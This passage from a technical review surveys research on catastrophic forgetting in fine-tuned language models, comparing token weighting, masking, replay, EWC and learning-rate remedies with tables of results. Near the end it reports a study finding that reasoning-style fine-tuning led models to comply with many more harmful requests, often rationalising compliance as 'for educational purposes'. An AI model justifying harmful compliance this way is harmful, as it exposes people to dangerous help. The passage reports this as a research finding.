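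| "WORKING" | new format | 0.001 | 2.4 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.8 |
| "7" (years) | new fact | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| "82", first time | error | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "82", second time | copied error | 0.97 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.07 |

EAFT is the only one of the three that trains the model on the label at close to full strength while giving almost no weight to the wrong sum. It also trains the model on the odd greeting. The label gets that weight only if the model is unsure how to begin a sentence. If the model would start with "The" 98% of the time, the label would count as a confident conflict and get little weight.

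For the same reason, Diao and colleagues warn against using EAFT to correct outdated facts. They add that if the starting model is confidently wrong, the method also preserves its errors.

### Weighting whole examples

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, weight whole examples and never update the weights. Their method, FLOW, runs the starting model once over the training set and gives each example the weight

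exp(−loss / median loss).

An example with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, one with twice the median loss has 0.14, and one with five times the median has 0.007. The formula solves a trade-off between favouring low-loss examples and spreading the weight evenly over the dataset.

Researchers fine-tuned two models on 395,000 mathematics problems to compare FLOW with standard SFT and with a penalty on how far the parameters move. They used GSM8K to test performance on the target task.

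| Model | Training | GSM8K | Common sense | General knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 24.5 | 57.2 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| | SFT | 63.4 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 16.8 |
| | penalty | 62.9 | 57.0 | 48.4 | 24.8 |
| | FLOW | 62.6 | 57.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 26.0 | 54.5 | 54.3 | 38.0 |
| | SFT | 67.0 | 50.7 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| | penalty | 66.9 | 53.6 | 51.3 | 33.6 |
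| | FLOW | 65.6 | 54.3 | 51.9 | 36.0 |

FLOW lost about one point on the target task and prevented most of the forgetting. The parameter penalty, which doesn't use the likelihood of the data, did almost as well. Down-weighting unlikely examples can therefore limit how far fine-tuning moves a model, but perhaps not much better than limiting the movement directly.

Down-weighting lowered accuracy on the new task more when that task had less in common with the old one. Sanyal and colleagues also fine-tuned an image classifier on six new sets of images. Standard training reached 91.8% accuracy on the new sets, but accuracy on the original set fell from 79.0% to 36.9%. FLOW kept 76.1% on the original set but reached only 86.3% on the new ones. Their analysis of a simplified linear model suggests that the weights slow training in a direction close to the one that leads from the old solution to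 the new, so the model forgets less partly because it doesn't fully learn the new task.

Because FLOW compares each example with the median, it does not suppress a dataset in which everything is unlikely. If all the letter puzzles from the first section have a similar loss, they all get a weight of about 0.37, and a higher learning rate can make up for that. DFT would down-weight nearly every token in them. FLOW also down-weights a new label only slightly when the rest of the answer is easy. If the loss is an average per token, a label at p = 0.001 adds only 0.07 to the loss of a hundred-token answer, and the label has the same weight as every other token in it.

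Wu and colleagues had less success with whole-answer weights. When they weighted each answer by its full probability, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.8% on the five tests, compared with 15.9% before training, because the weights were so small that the model learned almost nothing. They then weighted each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This equals exp(−average loss), which is FLOW's formula with the median replaced by 1. The model averaged 17.2%, close to the 18.0% from ordinary SFT. When the model already assigns high probability to the data, these weights are nearly the same for every answer, so training hardly differs from SFT.

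### When a small weight acts like deletion

A weight of 0.001 differs in principle from a mask because the token still contributes a small gradient and could become likely with enough training. To estimate how long that would take, suppose the model chooses between the demonstrated token and one alternative, and each training step moves their logits directly. The table shows the number of steps needed to raise the demonstrated token's probability to 0.5, relative to SFT at the same learning rate.

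| Starting p | SFT | InfoSFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 15 | 128 |

If SFT needs four steps to teach a label that starts at 0.001, DFT needs more than 500, while the mathematics runs by Wu and colleagues lasted about 390. Doubling DFT's learning rate, so that its updates match SFT's at p = 0.5, would halve the figures in its column, but DFT would still need 64 times as many steps as SFT for this label. In a real model, training on related text can also make the token likely, so these numbers illustrate the scale of the effect rather than predict it.

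Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence from mathematics, where models already know a lot. They compared the loss 1 − p with the standard loss restricted to tokens with a probability of at least 0.2. For each of the four models they trained, the two losses gave average scores less than two points apart, so for this data it hardly mattered whether unlikely tokens had a small weight or none.

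Recomputing the weights during training gives an unlikely token a chance to recover, but it can also keep the token from being learned. With SFT, when a token becomes less likely, the next demonstration of it has a slightly stronger effect, which counteracts the drop. With DFT, a drop from 0.01 to 0.005 halves the token's weight, so the next demonstration does less to reverse it. If "WORKING" opened 40% of the demonstrations and ordinary wording opened the rest, the model's probability of opening with "WORKING" would settle near 40% under SFT but gradually fall toward zero under DFT. If every demonstration opened with "WORKING", no competing token would be reinforced at that position, and the main obstacle would be slow learning at the start.

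Measurements by Wu and colleagues fit this account. After SFT, most tokens in the training answers were more likely than before. After DFT, many were close to certain, but others were less likely than before training. The least likely tokens were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", which suggests that in mathematics the lock-out mainly affects replaceable wording. The same lock-out could also keep a model from learning a label that a developer wants in every answer.

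EAFT can also prevent the model from learning some tokens. Diao and colleagues found that the training loss on high-entropy tokens fell about as fast with EAFT as with SFT. On low-entropy tokens, the loss fell towards zero with SFT but stayed roughly constant with EAFT. The model remained confident in the token it already preferred, so the weight on the conflicting training token remained small.

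Fixed weights such as FLOW's avoid this feedback, but they can't change as the model improves. An example with five times the median loss keeps its weight of 0.007 even after the model has learned enough from easier examples to make use of it.

An alternative to down-weighting unlikely tokens is to lower the learning rate when the loss is high, which leaves an unlikely label with the same weight as the words around it in each step. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound on forgetting in one training step that is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. Its schedule keeps this product roughly constant, so a loss four times as high halves the learning rate. Training therefore starts slowly on unfamiliar data and speeds up as the loss falls.

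## The remedies compared on the same data

Most of the studies so far test one remedy against ordinary SFT, each with its own models, data and settings, so a gain from masking in one study is hard to compare with a gain from rewriting in another. A few studies have tested several remedies side by side.

### Code and mathematics

Wu, Tam and colleagues compared four kinds of training answers: the originals, answers the model generated itself, rewritten originals, and originals masked with STM. For the self-generated set, the model produced 32 answers to each problem, and the researchers kept the correct one with the lowest perplexity. For the rewritten set, they used Yang and colleagues' method but dropped rewrites with wrong results. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters.

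The table gives accuracy on the target task, average accuracy on four other tests, and the GPU time needed to prepare the answers.

| Model and training set | Answers | Target | Other tests | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | before training | 59.3 | 50.7 | – |
| | original | 57.9 | 29.6 | none |
| | self-generated | 61.6 | 52.7 | 16.8 hours |
| | rewritten | 54.1 | 49.2 | 37 minutes |
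| | masked | 61.1 | 51.8 | 4.5 minutes |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | before training | 31.4 | 57.6 | – |
| | original | 25.8 | 48.7 | none |
| | self-generated | 34.4 | 59.5 | at least 2 days |
| | rewritten | 32.9 | 59.1 | 29 minutes |
| | masked | 33.4 | 58.0 | 7 minutes |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | before training | 51.1 | 43.8 | – |
| | original | 40.0 | 29.7 | none |
| | self-generated | 53.4 | 38.5 | 12 hours |
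| | rewritten | 48.4 | 40.4 | 30 minutes |
| | masked | 51.1 | 43.7 | 5 minutes |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | before training | 28.1 | 49.5 | – |
| | original | 21.7 | 26.7 | none |
| | self-generated | 30.9 | 48.5 | at least 2 days |
| | rewritten | 20.0 | 42.4 | 39 minutes |
| | masked | 30.3 | 48.4 | 8 minutes |

The paper summarises forgetting as the average percentage change in the other scores. For Llama fine-tuned on MBPP, the change was −34.7% with the original answers, +3.1% with self-generated ones, −5.3% with rewritten ones and −0.2% with masking. More than half of the 34.7% drop comes from GSM8K, where the score fell by three quarters.

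Self-generated answers gave the highest target score in all four cases, even though the model produced a correct answer for only 213 of the 374 MBPP problems. Masking scored within a point of them in three cases and took a small fraction of the time. Rewriting did worst of the three remedies on the target task, and in three cases it left the model below its starting score.

Ordinary SFT also lowered the target score in every case, so a remedy could do well here just by preventing damage. On MBPP, masking gave Gemma no gain and helped Llama solve seven more of the 378 problems. Wu, Tam and colleagues also trained Llama on the original answers with a KL penalty, which keeps the model's predictions close to the starting model's. The parameters moved so little that the paper reports the change as 0, yet the model solved five more problems than before. The experiment therefore tests how well each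 method refines skills the models already have, and gives little evidence of how well the models learn new ones.

### Translation with eleven methods

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) chose a task that can require much more learning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on a million sentence pairs to translate Amharic, Arabic or Spanish into English. Before training, the model could barely translate Amharic, a language of Ethiopia. They measured translation quality with COMET, a score from a model trained to rate translations, and general ability with the average score on eight tests, including mathematics, coding and reading.

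Four of the eleven methods rely on the model's predictions for the translation data: masking the tokens with the highest perplexity, masking only confident conflicts, applying EAFT's entropy weights, and adding a KL penalty. The first method here masks a chosen percentage of tokens instead of all tokens above a fixed perplexity.

Other methods leave the loss on unlikely tokens alone and protect old abilities with examples of them. Replay mixes general instruction data into the training set. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss:

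λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ⁰ is its value before fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the log probability of the old examples with respect to that parameter. It is large for parameters that strongly affect the model's predictions on the old examples, so EWC holds those parameters nearly in place and lets the others move. EWC needs the old examples only once, before training starts.

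For each method, the table shows the setting with the highest sum of the two scores, with COMET first and the general average second.

| Training | Amharic | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.6 / 44.9 | 75.8 / 44.9 | 81.3 / 44.9 |
| SFT | 71.5 / 38.6 | 84.3 / 36.8 | 86.2 / 37.9 |
| masking | 65.9 / 39.1 | 81.9 / 41.3 | 84.6 / 42.0 |
| conflict masking | 71.0 / 39.9 | 84.3 / 37.9 | 86.2 / 38.5 |
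| EAFT | 71.6 / 38.9 | 84.2 / 37.9 | 86.2 / 38.8 |
| KL penalty | 71.2 / 39.7 | 83.7 / 38.6 | 86.1 / 38.3 |
| replay | 69.1 / 40.7 | 83.8 / 40.8 | 86.1 / 40.7 |
| EWC | 70.9 / 42.4 | 83.3 / 44.0 | 85.9 / 44.2 |

EWC offered the best compromise between learning and forgetting in all three languages. It scored at most one COMET point lower than SFT and prevented 60% to 90% of the forgetting. For almost every run of another method, some EWC setting did better on both scores. EAFT learned as much as SFT but forgot nearly as much.

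Masking was a poor trade-off in Amharic, where it lowered COMET by 5.6 points and preserved only half a point of general ability. In Arabic it lowered COMET by 2.4 points and preserved 4.5 points of general ability, and in Spanish the figures were 1.6 and 4.1. Scholz and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the amount of learning required rather than from the language itself.

This is plausible given what the masks would hide. A model that can't read Amharic can predict the next word only from the English so far. It might assign a high probability to "the" after "sold", but not to "goats", so the unlikely tokens include many of the words that carry the source sentence's meaning. The starting model's predictions determine the mask, so these words stay masked even after the model has learned some Amharic. The model can already translate Spanish, so more of the unlikely tokens there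 are probably alternative wordings.

However, masking kept a larger share of SFT's COMET gain in Amharic (78%) than in Arabic (72%) or Spanish (67%). It lost more points in Amharic because there was more to gain. Part of the difference in protection may come from how the researchers selected the settings. Adding the two scores favours a light mask when there are 26 points of COMET to gain, as in Amharic, and the selected mask covered 15% of tokens there but 25% in the other languages.

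### The same methods on a larger model

Scholz and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to translate between English and Spanish or Arabic, in both directions. They also tested whether the model still followed instructions about the translation, such as to use a formal tone, change a person's grammatical gender, or shorten the text. Each cell below lists the COMET score, the general average, and the average score for following these instructions, in that order.

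| Training | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| none | 86.0 / 66.8 / 71.1 | 84.4 / 66.8 / 66.8 |
| SFT | 87.0 / 55.8 / 32.3 | 86.7 / 58.5 / 28.9 |
| masking | 86.5 / 53.0 / 32.5 | 86.2 / 56.0 / 30.0 |
| conflict masking | 87.0 / 55.0 / 31.5 | 86.8 / 57.5 / 25.2 |
| EAFT | 87.0 / 57.8 / 31.9 | 86.8 / 60.1 / 24.9 |
| replay, all general data | 86.9 / 60.0 / 34.5 | 86.7 / 60.4 / 26.9 |
| replay, 800 general and 1,600 control examples | 87.0 / 60.6 / 67.0 | 86.8 / 61.9 / 51.8 |
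| EWC, 10,000 general examples | 87.0 / 65.1 / 35.3 | 86.6 / 66.1 / 32.7 |
| selective decay | 86.8 / 60.2 / 53.3 | 86.6 / 63.2 / 39.7 |

Masking now led to more forgetting than SFT, as well as less learning. The 8B model already translated Spanish well and had only about a point of COMET to gain, so the amount it had to learn cannot explain this reversal. The cause could be the model size, the data or the translation directions, which all changed between the two experiments, or the settings, which the researchers chose for the small model and only slightly readjusted.

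The reversal is also smaller without DROP, a reading test on which scores varied widely, from 25.1 with masking to 65.8 with LoRA in the Spanish runs. With DROP excluded, masking trails SFT by 1.6 points instead of 2.8 in Spanish, and by 0.9 instead of 2.5 in Arabic.

The results for conflict masking show how noisy DROP is. In the Spanish run, about a quarter of the tokens in each batch had low entropy and about a quarter had low probability, but on average only 0.36 tokens per batch had both. Conflict masking therefore removed almost nothing and should match SFT. Their averages on the seven tests other than DROP agree to within 0.1 points in both languages, but their DROP scores differ by 6 to 7 points, enough to change the general average by almost a point. Without DROP, EAFT's lead over SFT shrinks from about 2 points to 0.9. EAFT targets confident conflicts, so it probably had little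 to correct in this data.

Scholz and colleagues attribute the weak protection from masking, EAFT and the KL penalty to the fact that these methods restrict how the model changes on translation prompts, where it has to change, but don't constrain its answers to other prompts. This explanation fits a small experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), in which a KL penalty on replayed old text led to less forgetting than any other method tested. The model could generate the replayed text itself, without a prompt, so replay may be possible when the original data is unavailable.

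But masking did protect unrelated abilities in the experiments by Wu, Tam and colleagues. One difference is that they trained for a few hundred steps, compared with about 15,600 here. Masking may slow a model's drift enough to protect those abilities in a short run but not in a long one.

### What replay and EWC protect

EWC preserved general ability almost completely, but the model stopped following instructions about its translations. After fine-tuning with SFT or EWC, it used the informal form of address in Spanish when the prompt asked for the formal one. Scholz and colleagues suggest that training on translations keeps changing the parameters used to follow these instructions, since following them is part of translating. This is a hypothesis, because they did not measure how far individual parameters moved.

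Replaying examples of the controls preserved them, but only for prompts worded like those examples. When the training examples phrased the instructions differently from the test, the Spanish control score was 33.7, close to SFT's 32.3. Replaying examples of one control did not preserve another. When the training data included gender examples, accuracy on gender rose from 51.5% before training to 77.9%, but accuracy on formality was 53.7%, slightly below SFT's 56.1%.

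Among the methods that use no control examples, only selective decay kept a substantial part of these abilities. It pulls parameters back towards their starting values, but only when an update appears to be heading towards a higher loss. Excluding DROP, it came within a point of EWC on general ability, and it needs no old data.

The paper gives two general-ability results for EWC on the Spanish 8B model. Its abstract reports a drop of 1.7 points, from 66.8 to 65.1, for the version that calculated F from 10,000 general examples. The illustration on its first page shows 63.3, a drop of 3.5 points, for a version that used 800 general examples and 1,600 control examples. That version's individual test scores average 63.1, so the 63.3 is probably a small error.

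Replay can make training much longer, but a small amount of replay seems to be enough. Mixing in all the general data, about 909,000 examples, increased training time on four A100 GPUs from 16.9 to 53.5 hours. The mix with 800 general and 1,600 control examples took 15.5 hours and did at least as well on the general average.

Masking took 127 GPU hours (21.2 hours on six A100s), EAFT took 104 and SFT took 68. Training rarely speeds up in proportion to the number of GPUs, so these totals overstate the extra work. EWC took 14.8 hours on two newer H200 GPUs, so its time can't be compared directly with the others.

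### One learning rate or many

Scholz and colleagues used a single learning rate for all methods that train the full model. They varied λ for EWC, which gave a range of compromises between SFT and the starting model, but they report only one ordinary SFT result for each language. SFT at a lower learning rate would also have learned less and forgotten less, and it might have matched some of the EWC runs.

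To compare methods, researchers train with each one at many settings and plot the gain on the new task against the loss of old abilities, which produces a learning-forgetting curve. A learning rate of zero gives no gain and no loss, and higher rates usually bring more of both until training becomes unstable. One method is better than another if the model learns more with it at every level of forgetting. If two methods lie on the same curve, one can appear to cause less forgetting only because the researchers chose a setting at which it changes the model less.

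*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) draws such curves by varying the main settings of each method, and *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses more than 40 learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.01.

Testing more learning rates can reverse the result of a comparison. An earlier study found that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces this result when each method uses only the rate at which it learns best. But across many rates, there was always a full fine-tuning run that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

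Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) did the same for on-policy self-distillation in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. In this method, developed by Shenfeld and colleagues, the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the demonstration. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same tool-use data with different learning rates and batch sizes. A lower rate and a smaller batch reduced SFT's tool-use score by 1.03 points, or one question on this 97-question test, and preserved 9.27 more points of earlier ability. With similar changes, SFT also learned chemistry and then tool use without losing the chemistry, although Shenfeld and colleagues had found that it forgot each skill once training moved on.

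The table compares the two methods after a search over settings. The first results column uses the setting with the best sum of gain and retention. The other two columns show the largest gain among settings that lost at most 2 or 3 points of earlier ability on separate validation questions.

| Task | Method | Gain / loss at best sum | Gain, loss up to 2 | Gain, loss up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
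| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 / 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| | self-distillation | 37.0 / 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 / 2.7 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| | self-distillation | 28.5 / 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 / 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| | self-distillation | 26.7 / 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

Self-distillation and SFT performed about equally on chemistry and tool use, but self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam questions, where SFT could not make large gains without forgetting. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates. Choosing settings only by performance on the new task was risky for both methods. On chemistry, doing so raised SFT's score by another 2.2 points but lowered its earlier abilities by 7.1 points.

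A full search takes a lot of computation because it requires testing old abilities after every run. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the distance the parameters moved was a usable warning sign of severe forgetting. They propose a search that raises the learning rate if a run loses at most 2 points of earlier ability and lowers it otherwise. For SFT, this required 4 runs per task instead of 21. The search found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, but its setting for the bar exam was 2.7 points worse than the best.

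### A comparison on invented facts

Lowering the learning rate has a greater downside when the model has to learn new facts. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* compares several remedies on questions about 200 invented authors. It reports SFT results at two learning rates, the one that was best for the new facts and the highest one that kept the loss of general ability under 2 points. The table also includes TALR, which weights each token by a power of its probability. In each cell, the first number is accuracy on the new facts and the second is the average change on four general tests.

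| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 53.5 / 0 | 52.8 / 0 |
| SFT, best rate for the facts | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| SFT, low rate | 65.8 / −1.5 | 69.5 / −1.4 |
| STM | 53.8 / +0.6 | 50.8 / −3.4 |
| DFT | 55.8 / −1.1 | 58.8 / −4.2 |
| TALR | 62.5 / −2.5 | 63.3 / −4.8 |
| FLOW | 77.5 / −8.0 | 76.0 / −12.2 |
| loss-adaptive rate | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

With Llama, ordinary SFT at one of its two learning rates did better on both measures than each of the four methods that mask or down-weight unlikely data. With Qwen, ordinary SFT outperformed only TALR on both measures. STM and DFT caused slightly less forgetting in Qwen than low-rate SFT did, but they taught it almost none of the facts.

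The researchers tried a range of learning rates for these four methods and reported the run with the highest validation score on the new facts, so the models would probably not have learned much more at a different rate. They kept STM's cut-off at a perplexity of 2.5. With looser cut-offs, the models learned more facts, but forgetting rose to about the level of ordinary SFT.

The loss-adaptive schedule lowers the learning rate while the loss is high. With it, both models learned about as many facts as with SFT at its best learning rate, and they forgot little. With low-rate SFT, they learned 15 to 18 points less, so the timing of the low learning rate seems to matter for new facts, as well as how low it is.

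## Is low likelihood the cause of the damage?

Filtering, regeneration and down-weighting are all based on the assumption that training on unlikely tokens damages a model. Some of the results so far don't fit this assumption well. In several experiments, a lower learning rate prevented much of the forgetting on the same training data, and Chen and colleagues found heavy forgetting in small models trained on their own answers.

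If low likelihood causes the damage, less likely data should do more damage whatever it contains, and likely data should be fairly safe. Training on unlikely tokens at full weight should also do harm even if the developer changes something else. Masking unlikely tokens helped in experiments by Wu, Tam and colleagues, but this doesn't show that low likelihood was the cause. A mask also makes the model change less overall and keeps it from learning another writer's habits, and either effect could be the real reason that masking works.

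### Training on another model's answers

A 2026 study tested the assumption that low likelihood causes the damage, using many pairs of models. In each pair, researchers trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to prompts from Alpaca, a general chat dataset. The students included Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Most of the training used LoRA. The researchers then tested each student on 200 problems each from IFEval (instruction following), MMLU (general knowledge), MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems.

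Most students kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some did much worse on the two mathematics tests, especially on harder problems. Removing the mathematics prompts from Alpaca made no difference. Qwen models also lost ability after training on answers from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the students were not simply imitating weaker teachers.

The student's perplexity on the teacher's answers correlated only weakly with the loss of ability. Lists of three-digit numbers written by Llama 3.1 8B had a higher perplexity than the chat answers, but training students on them did much less damage. The researchers also had models write answers while instructed to talk like a pirate, then trained the models on those answers without the instruction. A model would hardly ever write such text unprompted, yet training on it did little harm except on IFEval, which penalises some features of pirate talk.

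### Why perplexity can mislead

The number lists are weaker evidence than they seem. When a source Q writes the training text, the average loss of a model P is

entropy of Q + KL(Q ‖ P).

Only the KL term gives the model anything to learn. Suppose that teacher and student both pick digits uniformly at random. Each digit then has p = 0.1 and a perplexity of 10, but the average gradient on its logit is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, because updates towards one digit cancel updates towards the others. If every answer instead opens with the same label, and the student initially gives that label p = 0.1, the perplexity is also 10, but the average gradient on the label's logit has a magnitude of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

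The lists therefore show that perplexity is a poor guide to how much training will change a model. They are weak evidence about tokens that are unlikely but always the same. They are also short, so the students may have had less to learn from. The pirate answers are better evidence because their unusual wording is consistent, so its effects on the model should not cancel out.

### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

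The researchers attribute the damage to training on another model's answers, which forces the student into a reasoning style that it uses badly. By style they mean habits such as how a model breaks up a problem, what it checks and how it sets out its working. For example, Qwen models normally format their mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely uses LaTeX in chat.

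The main evidence is that the damage is easy to undo. The researchers took students trained on Llama's answers and retrained them on a small number of chat answers that the same students had written before the damage. This usually restored most of the lost performance quickly, even though the chat answers were unrelated to the test problems. A little general chat can't teach olympiad mathematics, so the students must have kept the ability.

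Other tests changed when the new style applied:

- Students trained on a mix of their own answers and the teacher's, with a different tag in the prompt for each, lost ability only under the teacher's tag.
- Some Qwen3 models can answer with or without a separate stretch of reasoning. Training them on the teacher's answers with reasoning switched off did little harm to their performance with it switched on.
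- Starting a damaged Qwen model's solution with text from the undamaged model improved its accuracy much faster than the same text improved Llama models. The opening therefore did more than give away part of the solution.

Some results do not fit this explanation neatly. If the training prompts include examples of the teacher's answers, the student should not need to adopt the style as its own. This partly protected Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but helped Llama 70B and Qwen3 4B less. With up to 64 attempts per olympiad problem, a damaged Qwen3 30B came closer to its original performance but did not reach it. When the researchers trained all parameters instead of using LoRA, Llama 70B recovered only partly. The pirate result also limits what "style" can mean here, since a model's wording can apparently change a great deal without harm if it still reasons in its own way.

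Joshi and colleagues found a similar split, with most of the forgetting on tests where the model has to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution, and comparatively stable scores on multiple-choice tests. However, almost any damage would produce this split. If the chance of a mistake rises from 0.1% to 0.5% per step, accuracy on a one-step answer barely changes, but the chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake falls from 82% to 37%. The tag experiment is stronger evidence, because general damage should have appeared under both tags.

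### Same content, different writer

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports a more controlled test. GPT-4.1 wrote answers that expressed a trait, such as concern for animal welfare. Then either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote them. Training on the student's rewrites preserved more accuracy on GPQA, the test of hard science questions, but taught the trait less strongly. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered GPQA accuracy, while rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B preserved it about as well as the student's. A related model probably shares both the student's habits and its word probabilities, so either could explain this result.

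De la Fuente and Conmy's larger experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that unlikely tokens do the damage. They trained Qwen3-32B on reasoning and answers that Claude Opus had written to instil a particular outlook, and its GPQA accuracy fell. When they mixed in Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the outlook, even though Claude's answers were still in the training set. Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not restore accuracy, so diluting the data was not enough on its own.

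The order of training also mattered. Adding Qwen's answers only after the other training let accuracy recover, but the outlook faded. In a separate single run, later training on the model's own answers undid up to 88% of the change in behaviour. Later training that repairs the damage can therefore also undo what the developer wanted to teach.

### Distance from the starting model

Training a model on its own earlier answers also moves it back towards where it started, so the recovery is expected if forgetting depends on how far a model has moved. *RL's Razor* measures this distance by KL divergence on the new task's prompts, which is large when the fine-tuned model gives little probability to what the starting model would have written.

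Shenfeld and colleagues compared KL divergence with many other predictors of forgetting, using a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fit both SFT and RL. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the network's internal activations explained 52% to 55%.

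This experiment also helps separate the effect of distance from that of likelihood. The network first trained on labels drawn uniformly from the correct digits, so it should have started fine-tuning with a probability of about 0.2 on each of the five even labels. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0, which gives that label a pull of 0.8. Another drew its labels from the error-free distribution closest to the network's own, which would have been spread over all five. If the network had learned the uniform distribution, it gave a typical label about the same probability in both datasets, but the pulls nearly cancelled in the second. Training on the second dataset caused less forgetting than RL, while ordinary SFT caused more.

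The link is weaker in language models. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, and the correlation of 0.52 reported by Chen and colleagues means it explained only about 27% in theirs. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on the new task would disrupt old abilities. If the divergence were the direct cause, penalising it should prevent forgetting, but a KL penalty on translation prompts gave little protection in Scholz and colleagues' experiments. That penalty may have been too weak to test this properly.

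How much the model's outputs change on old prompts may matter more. EWC did best in that comparison, and half the sum in its penalty approximates the KL divergence on the old examples if the parameter changes are small and we ignore interactions between parameters.

### Learning rate

Changing the learning rate doesn't change the data or its likelihood before training. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports an experiment in which models with 6 million parameters learned English and then trained on Spanish at different learning rates until they all reached the same loss. Most of the Spanish text must have been very unlikely at the start, yet the models trained at lower rates forgot less English. Below a certain point, lowering the rate further helped little.

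Joshi and colleagues also revisited the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from SFT, training Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions. With different settings, SFT improved MMLU performance more than it had in the original run and caused essentially no forgetting. In their tool-use runs, severe forgetting began early, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a low learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general ability but did not always eliminate it. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), SFT on instruction data always lowered the average score on six general tasks, though by less at lower rates.

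The learning rate also doesn't fully explain the damage, because it leaves open what a high rate damages. The obvious candidate for the rest of the explanation is distance from the starting model. Joshi and colleagues found no difference in parameter movement between runs with and without severe forgetting, but parameter movement also predicted forgetting poorly in *RL's Razor*.

### Longer training and repetition

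More passes over long reasoning answers can reverse early drops in test scores. If fitting unlikely answers were harmful in itself, more passes should make those drops worse. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics answers written by Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, the model was better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. Over eight epochs, scores on several other tests first fell and then rose above their starting level.

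During the dip, the model wrote very long answers and kept exploring unproductive paths. As scores recovered, its answers became shorter and correct ones contained more checking. The model seems to have picked up the look of a new reasoning style before it could use it. This pattern is hard to explain only by how far training moved the model, since more training would normally move it further. The recovery also depended on the model's ability. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test. All of these were raw pretrained models, so the results are better evidence that new abilities spread to other tasks than that old ones survive.

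Repeating examples did not cause the damage either. With the number of training steps fixed at 640, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang et al., 2026) likewise reports that two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them. Ren and colleagues saw clear overfitting mainly when they trained for 16 epochs at a constant learning rate twice the usual one.

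The kind of answer mattered more. The table shows Qwen3-14B-Base after eight epochs on the same questions with different answers.

| Training answers | MATH500 | Coding | GPQA | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning and solution | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, solution only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| short human solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

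Ren and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last row to the low quality of the human solutions, many of which skip steps. But these solutions also differ in style and were probably less likely under the model, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the poor results.

The safety results do isolate the effect of reasoning. Training on the full answers made the models comply with many more harmful requests, while training on the solutions alone had a much smaller effect. After training on the full answers, 67% of the model's responses to such requests contained a rationalisation such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31% after training on the solutions alone and 6% before training. The problem-solving habit that helped in science and coding apparently also led the model to justify complying with requests it would otherwise have refused.

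### Fitting the data almost perfectly

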